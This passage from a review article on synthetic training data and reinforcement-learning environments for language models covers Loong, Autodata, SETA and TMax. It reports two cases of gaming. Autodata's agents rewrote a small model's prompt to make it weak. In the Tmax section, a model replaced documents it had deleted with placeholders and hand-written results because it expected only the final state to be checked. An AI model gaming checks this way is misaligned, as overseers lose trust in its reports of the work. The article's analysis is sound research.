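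Faulty questions could also explain the low scores. DeepSeek-R1 rejected 29.8% of the Evol-Instruct questions, and another 14.0% had code that did not run. Huang and colleagues do not say whether they removed the rejected questions before measuring accuracy. If they removed only those whose code did not run, about 65% of the rest would be sound, and a model that answered every sound question correctly and no others would score about 65%. The actual scores were 62.0% and 70.3%, so faulty questions alone could produce roughly these results, even if the sound questions were no harder than before.

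However, the rejected items were not necessarily faulty. DeepSeek-R1 was both the judge and one of the two models tested, so if a question was too hard for it, it could both wrongly reject the question and answer it incorrectly. Someone would have to examine the questions the models got wrong to tell whether they were faulty. *MathDebugger* (2025) offers a useful checklist of faults in synthetic math questions: ambiguous wording, missing information, contradictory conditions and unrealistic situations.

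The Evol-Instruct questions were also the closest in meaning to the seeds, with an average similarity above 0.90 (1 is the closest possible match), compared with 0.77 for few-shot questions. Huang and colleagues still consider Evol-Instruct highly valuable for training because they believe its questions require deeper reasoning.

### Does this kind of data improve a model?

Huang and colleagues did not train a model on Loong's data, so they could not test that belief. In April 2025, the team had announced it was already training models of different sizes and would publish the results in its upcoming paper, but the paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work. The project's repository has scripts for it but no results, and the abstract of *Loong* on the NeurIPS site mentions none.

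The paper's conclusion describes Loong as a framework for "aligning" language models. The word here means something closer to further training for better reasoning than to alignment in AI safety, which usually means making a model's goals and behavior match what people intend or value. Loong checks only whether an answer is correct, so a model could pass every check and still deceive its users or help with a crime. This is true even with the "Security & Safety" domain, which consists of cryptography puzzles.

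He, Weir and colleagues (2026) tested Loong's hypothesis about code by training models. Their paper, *ReSyn*, cites Loong as earlier work but uses its own pipeline, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote logic and algorithm puzzles. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The model started at 65.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Rewarding it for matching answers that Claude had reasoned out in words raised the score to 68.8%, while rewarding it for matching answers from Claude's code raised the score to 74.9%.

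In the third version, Claude wrote programs that check a proposed solution directly, and the score reached 75.2%. Such programs can make a reference answer unnecessary. For example, checking that a completed Sudoku grid follows the rules is much easier than solving the puzzle. The results support Loong's approach, although on a harder version of the benchmark all three methods scored about 14%, within half a point of each other, up from 11.2%.

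*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta, 2026) directly compared data from a group of agents with data from a single prompt, which the CAMEL team had not done. In this system, a main agent directs a challenger, which uses a source document to write a question and criteria for grading the answers. A small model and a much larger one attempt the question, and a judge scores their answers. For questions about computer science papers, the agents kept a question only if the large model averaged at least 65%, the small one scored below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. Otherwise the challenger received feedback and tried again. A successful question took 6.6 rounds on average.

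The researchers then trained the small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with reinforcement learning on equal amounts of each kind of data. The table gives its scores out of 100.

| Test | Before training | Single-prompt data | Agent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, single-prompt questions | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Computer science, agent questions | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| Law (PRBench-Legal) | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
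| Math and physics (Principia) | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

The law result is the most convincing because the test came from outside the project and a separate grader, GPT-5, produced the scores in the table. The trained model also beat the untrained large model, which has about a hundred times as many parameters and scored 40.4. The computer science results are weaker evidence because one model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, supplied the rewards and graded the tests. In math and physics, the gain on the outside benchmark was only about one point. For about 55% of the newly correct answers on the agents' own math and physics questions, the original model had run out of space before finishing.

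These results are good evidence that agents can produce better training data than a single prompt. They don't show that the number of agents caused the improvement, because the agents also used more computing power and had access to the small model's performance on each question.

The law experiment also suggests that harder questions are not necessarily better for training. The single-prompt questions were too hard for the small model, which averaged 15.9% on them and often failed every attempt at a question, leaving reinforcement learning no correct answers to reward. The agents made the questions easier, raising the average to 28.3%, and the model learned more. So even if Evol-Instruct's physics questions are harder, they may not be better training data.

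The agents sometimes cheated, for example by changing the small model's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widens the gap between the two models without improving the question. Kulikov and colleagues partly solved this by restricting what the agents could do. They argue that people should remain involved in creating training data because it so strongly affects a model's abilities and safety.

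## Case 3: SETA and computer tasks built for reinforcement learning

While Loong produces questions with answers, SETA produces environments, which CAMEL-AI had called the "missing data" for agents. Each environment is a small computer task with four parts. A container, which works like a separate computer, holds the files and programs. An instruction describes the task, and a reference solution is a script that completes it. Tests check the container after the agent has finished. The agent works in a terminal, typing commands and reading the output, and may use any method that leaves the container in the right state.

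Shen and colleagues released 400 tasks in January 2026, and by July the collection, SETA-Env, had grown to 4,567. A pipeline called SETA-Synth built 3,255 of them from material people had posted online. A second pipeline, SETA-Evol, made the rest by altering existing tasks. Both pipelines used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

### From a question about Java dates to a task

SETA-Synth draws on Stack Overflow and two other question-and-answer forums, data science notebooks from Kaggle, and a collection of commands written by experts. The team uses signals such as votes and accepted answers to choose reliable material.

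In an example from Shen and colleagues, a newcomer to Java asks how to turn the text "Mon Mar 14 16:02:37 GMT 2011" into a date. The accepted answer gives a pattern that matches this layout. A linked question adds a second trap, that Java's calendar numbers months from zero, so January is month 0.

The Idea Agent reads these posts and drafts a task that uses both problems. In the task, a Java program is supposed to read a log of ten events and count them by month. It expects a different date format than the log uses, so it crashes on the first event. Fixing the crash exposes the second bug, which makes March come out as month 02.

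The Datapoint Agent then turns the draft into a working task. It writes the container's setup file, the faulty program, the instruction, a solution script that corrects both bugs, and the tests. The published tests check that the report has five lines, no month is numbered 00, April 2011 has three events, the counts add up to ten, and each line has the right format. An agent that fixed only the crash would pass three of these five tests.

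### What the checks catch and what they miss

Every task must pass two automatic checks. First, the pipeline runs the tests on the untouched container, and all of them must fail, because otherwise an agent could earn credit for doing nothing. The pipeline then runs the reference solution, and all the tests must pass, which shows that the task is possible.

Neither check involves the instruction. In the published Java task, the instruction places the program in a folder called "environment", but the setup file puts it somewhere else. The solution script uses the correct folder, so running it would not reveal the mistake. The mistake is harmless here because the agent starts in the correct folder.

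Another task could be passed only by luck. The task was to write a script that compresses project folders and produces a report, including the number "successfully archived". GPT-5.4 attempted it five times and always labeled that number `successfully_archived`. The tests accepted only `archived_successfully`, a label that appears nowhere in the instruction, and they had three more hidden requirements of the same kind. The reference solution still passed because one agent had written both the solution and the tests and used the same labels in each. Loong has a similar weakness when its code and its reasoning are based on the same misunderstanding.

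Asking the Datapoint Agent to review its own instruction for ambiguity did not help, so the team added a separate judge model with no memory of how the task was created. When every attempt at a task fails, the judge reads the instruction, the tests and the records of the attempts, and decides whether the task is hard or flawed. It found 94 flawed tasks, around 2%, and the team discarded them.

The judge reviews only tasks that every attempt failed, so it cannot find tests that are too easy to pass. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that such tests were by far the most common fault in their own terminal tasks. A model judge rated 76.4% of their first 14,601 tasks as having tests too weak to enforce the instruction, and another 10.9% as giving away the answer. A model trained on the repaired tasks scored 29.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, compared with 27.3% before the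 repairs. SETA's rate of weak tests may be quite different, but its two automatic checks would catch only the weakest tests.

Weak tests matter because models exploit them. During one benchmark task, a model trained by Ivison and colleagues accidentally deleted the documents it had to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. The attempt scored zero, but a weaker test might have rewarded it.

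### Learning from partial success

Shen and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt relative to a group of attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

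Suppose a task has four tests, and four attempts pass one, two, two and three of them.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compared with the average (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Compared with the average (0.5) | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |

With an all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from these attempts, even though the fourth was clearly the best. It also learns nothing from a task that it solves every time, because the rewards are again identical. The team therefore gives partial credit:

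r = (tests passed / total tests) + 0.2 if every test passes

This raised the share of tasks with useful differences in reward from 49% to 86%. (The paper's table of settings lists the bonus as 0.5, so it is unclear which value the team used.)

However, partial credit can reward useless work. On the five Java tests, an agent that fixed only the crash would earn 0.6 for a report in which every month is wrong. Also fixing the second bug would raise the reward to 1.2, so the agent still has a strong reason to finish.

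### Adjusting the difficulty

SETA-Evol is designed to produce tasks that the model being trained can sometimes solve. If the model succeeds in more than half of its attempts, an agent writes a harder version, for example by adding integrity checks and error recovery to a file-copying task. If the model succeeds at least once but in no more than half of its attempts, the agent keeps the difficulty about the same and changes the setting. For example, a task about an image program that would not create PDFs became one about a web server that would not deliver data files. If the model never succeeds but passes some tests, the agent simplifies the task.

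Making tasks easier is a sensible addition to Evol-Instruct, the method Loong uses mainly to make questions harder. In Meta's law experiment, too, a small model learned more from the easier questions.

To see whether the changes worked, the team compared Qwen3-8B's results on the new tasks and the originals. The median share of tests passed rose from 6% to 38% for the simplified tasks and fell from 83% to 69% for the harder ones. However, only 60% of the tasks meant to be harder turned out that way, compared with 77% of those meant to be easier. Chance may also explain part of the shift, because tasks picked for their low scores include some on which the model was unlucky, and it would tend to do better on those the second time even if the tasks hadn't changed.

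*Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a similar method, which estimates a task's pass rate before deciding whether to make it harder, easier or different. But in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to building tasks around one model's attempts, arguing that such tasks reflect that model's weaknesses and that useful failures become rare as it improves. Their agents instead make tasks longer, less familiar or dependent on rarer skills, regardless of which model is being trained. Their method raised the scores of two models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points, and did better than a method based on the model's own failures. They did not test SETA-Evol, and they still used the model's success rate to decide when to move to harder versions.

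Their search for starting material also shows how quickly a fixed collection becomes too easy. Only 127 of 47,678 public terminal environments met their standards. One requirement was that Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than those in SETA's experiments, solve the task in at most half of its attempts, so many of the rejected environments may have been sound but too easy.

### What training on SETA achieved

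Shen and colleagues had limited computing power, so they trained on only 560 of the 4,567 environments, after removing those that were too hard for the untrained model. Their main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks that people wrote and checked. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger one.

| Test | Model | Before | After |
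|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 10.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| CompileBench (15 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 40% |
| CRUST-Bench (100 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 15% | 24% |
| QuixBugs (80 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The Terminal-Bench figures for Qwen3-8B are averages of eight runs, but the paper's headline figure of 12% is from the best run. On version 2.0, training raised the number of tasks the model solved from about three to nine or ten, which is far more than the variation between runs.

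The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much weaker evidence because the gain is about three tasks, the new score has a margin of plus or minus 2.5 points, and the original score is given without a margin. Even 43% is well below what stronger models achieve. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3.7-Max at 69.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 74.5% on version 2.1, which corrects some of the tasks.

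SETA's tasks use the same file format as Terminal-Bench, and for the January release the Datapoint Agent worked from a modified version of the benchmark's guide for contributors. Some of the improvement could come from practice on very similar tasks. The last three tests in the table make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because they cover building software, translating programs from C to Rust, and repairing short programs. These tests allow four attempts per task. The most dramatic result was on CompileBench, where the number of tasks solved rose from one to six.

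Several rival teams checked their tasks for overlap with the benchmark, but Shen and colleagues do not report doing so. Their main case study is a benchmark task that involves setting up the nginx web server with rate limits and a custom error page. SETA-Evol's prompt for harder tasks also suggests nginx tasks with those two features. This may be a coincidence, since both are common requirements.

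In the case study, when the system reported that the command `sudo` was missing, the original Qwen3-8B tried to use `sudo` to install `sudo`. The trained model installed what it needed without `sudo` and passed all eight tests, while the original passed one. Shen and colleagues warn that more capable terminal agents could also help people break into systems or automate attacks.

Part of the gain may come from Qwen3-8B recovering its ability to reason before acting. The team had turned off the model's reasoning mode because its long chains of thought often used up the space for a response, but during training the model started to reason again before it acted. The original model passed only one test on the nginx task even with reasoning mode on, which is evidence against this explanation, but a single task is not enough to rule it out.

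### Practice compared with imitation

Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which also started from Qwen3-8B, scored slightly higher than SETA's model, at 13.0%, plus or minus 2.2. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, trained it to imitate attempts by a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Shen and colleagues put its training data at more than 254,000 examples, while Pi and colleagues' own figures add up to about 490,000.

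SETA's 560 tasks can't be compared directly with a count of training examples, because the model attempts each task many times. SETA's training settings specify 16 attempts per task on each of 40 passes through the data, so if training ran to the end, the model itself made about 358,000 attempts. SETA's advantage is that it didn't need a teacher to demonstrate solutions, although it did need Claude Opus 4.6 to write the tasks.

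Tests also play a smaller part in imitation. Pi and colleagues' model scored 12.4% when trained on all 264,207 synthetic attempts, and 5.1% when trained on just the 83,448 that had passed their tests. Discarding two-thirds of the data apparently did more harm than the mistakes in the failed attempts. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for a set of harder tasks, where keeping only the successful half of the attempts raised the score from 53.2% to 55.4%.

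Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,112 successful attempts by Kimi-K2.5. The share of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks it solved within 16 tries rose from 2.25% to 15.7%. The 2.25% figure is suspicious because the same model averaged 3.1% with a single try in the main experiment, and extra tries cannot reduce the number of tasks solved. Either the conditions differed or one of the figures is wrong.

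### Do more environments help?

SETA stands for "Scaling Environments for Terminal Agents", but the team did not compare training on 560 environments with training on fewer or more. It also did not train a model without the SETA-Evol tasks or without partial credit, so the contribution of each is unknown.

Ivison and colleagues ran the best outside test of the data. They trained Qwen3.5-9B separately on 13 datasets, including all of SETA-Env, using the same method. The table gives some of the scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which have margins of one to two points. TerminalTraj and SWE-Smith contain tasks built from software repositories.

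| Training data | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 5,138 | 15.9% |
| SETA-Env | 4,567 | 26.5% |
| SWE-Smith | 59,136 | 27.3% |
| Endless Terminals | 2,492 | 28.4% |
| TMax | 13,565 | 29.6% |

SETA-Env produced a solid improvement and ranked in the middle of the 13 datasets. The researchers' own dataset, TMax, ranked first. They built it with a simpler process, in which one model writes each task in a single step and a second model checks and repairs it. TMax is also about three times the size of SETA-Env, which Shen and colleagues call the largest open dataset of its kind.

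In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a model invent tasks without any human source material and kept those that OpenAI's o3 solved at least once in 16 attempts. Training with all-or-nothing rewards raised their own 8-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 1.1% to 6.7%. The tasks are so easy that Gemini 3 Flash solves 92% of them on the first try, yet training Qwen3.5-9B on them improved it at least as much as training it on SETA's tasks. By the end of training, however, Ivison and colleagues had to generate up to seven times as many attempts as they could use, because the model solved so many tasks every time.

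Writing the tasks may not require a powerful model, either. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote and repaired about 3,100 tasks for its own training, its score rose to 27.3%, slightly above the result for SETA-Env. Ivison and colleagues suggest that building a task can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku.

The table is weak evidence that the number of tasks hardly matters. Each run had 500 steps with eight tasks per step, so it learned from at most 4,000 groups of attempts, and most of SWE-Smith went unused.

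Wu and colleagues tested the question more directly, but used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They rebuilt environments from records of what earlier agents had done, then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on one solution from each of 17,558 environments. It scored 53.2%. Doubling the number of environments raised the score to 56.0%, while adding a second task or a second solution for each environment raised it to only 53.8% or 53.9%. These results favor adding environments, but the scores varied by three or four points between runs.

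Selecting training environments well may matter more than having many of them. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that its gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from reinforcement learning were on average 30% larger than TMax's, with fewer than 30% as many environments. The researchers particularly emphasize test quality, because the tests determine which behavior the training rewards.
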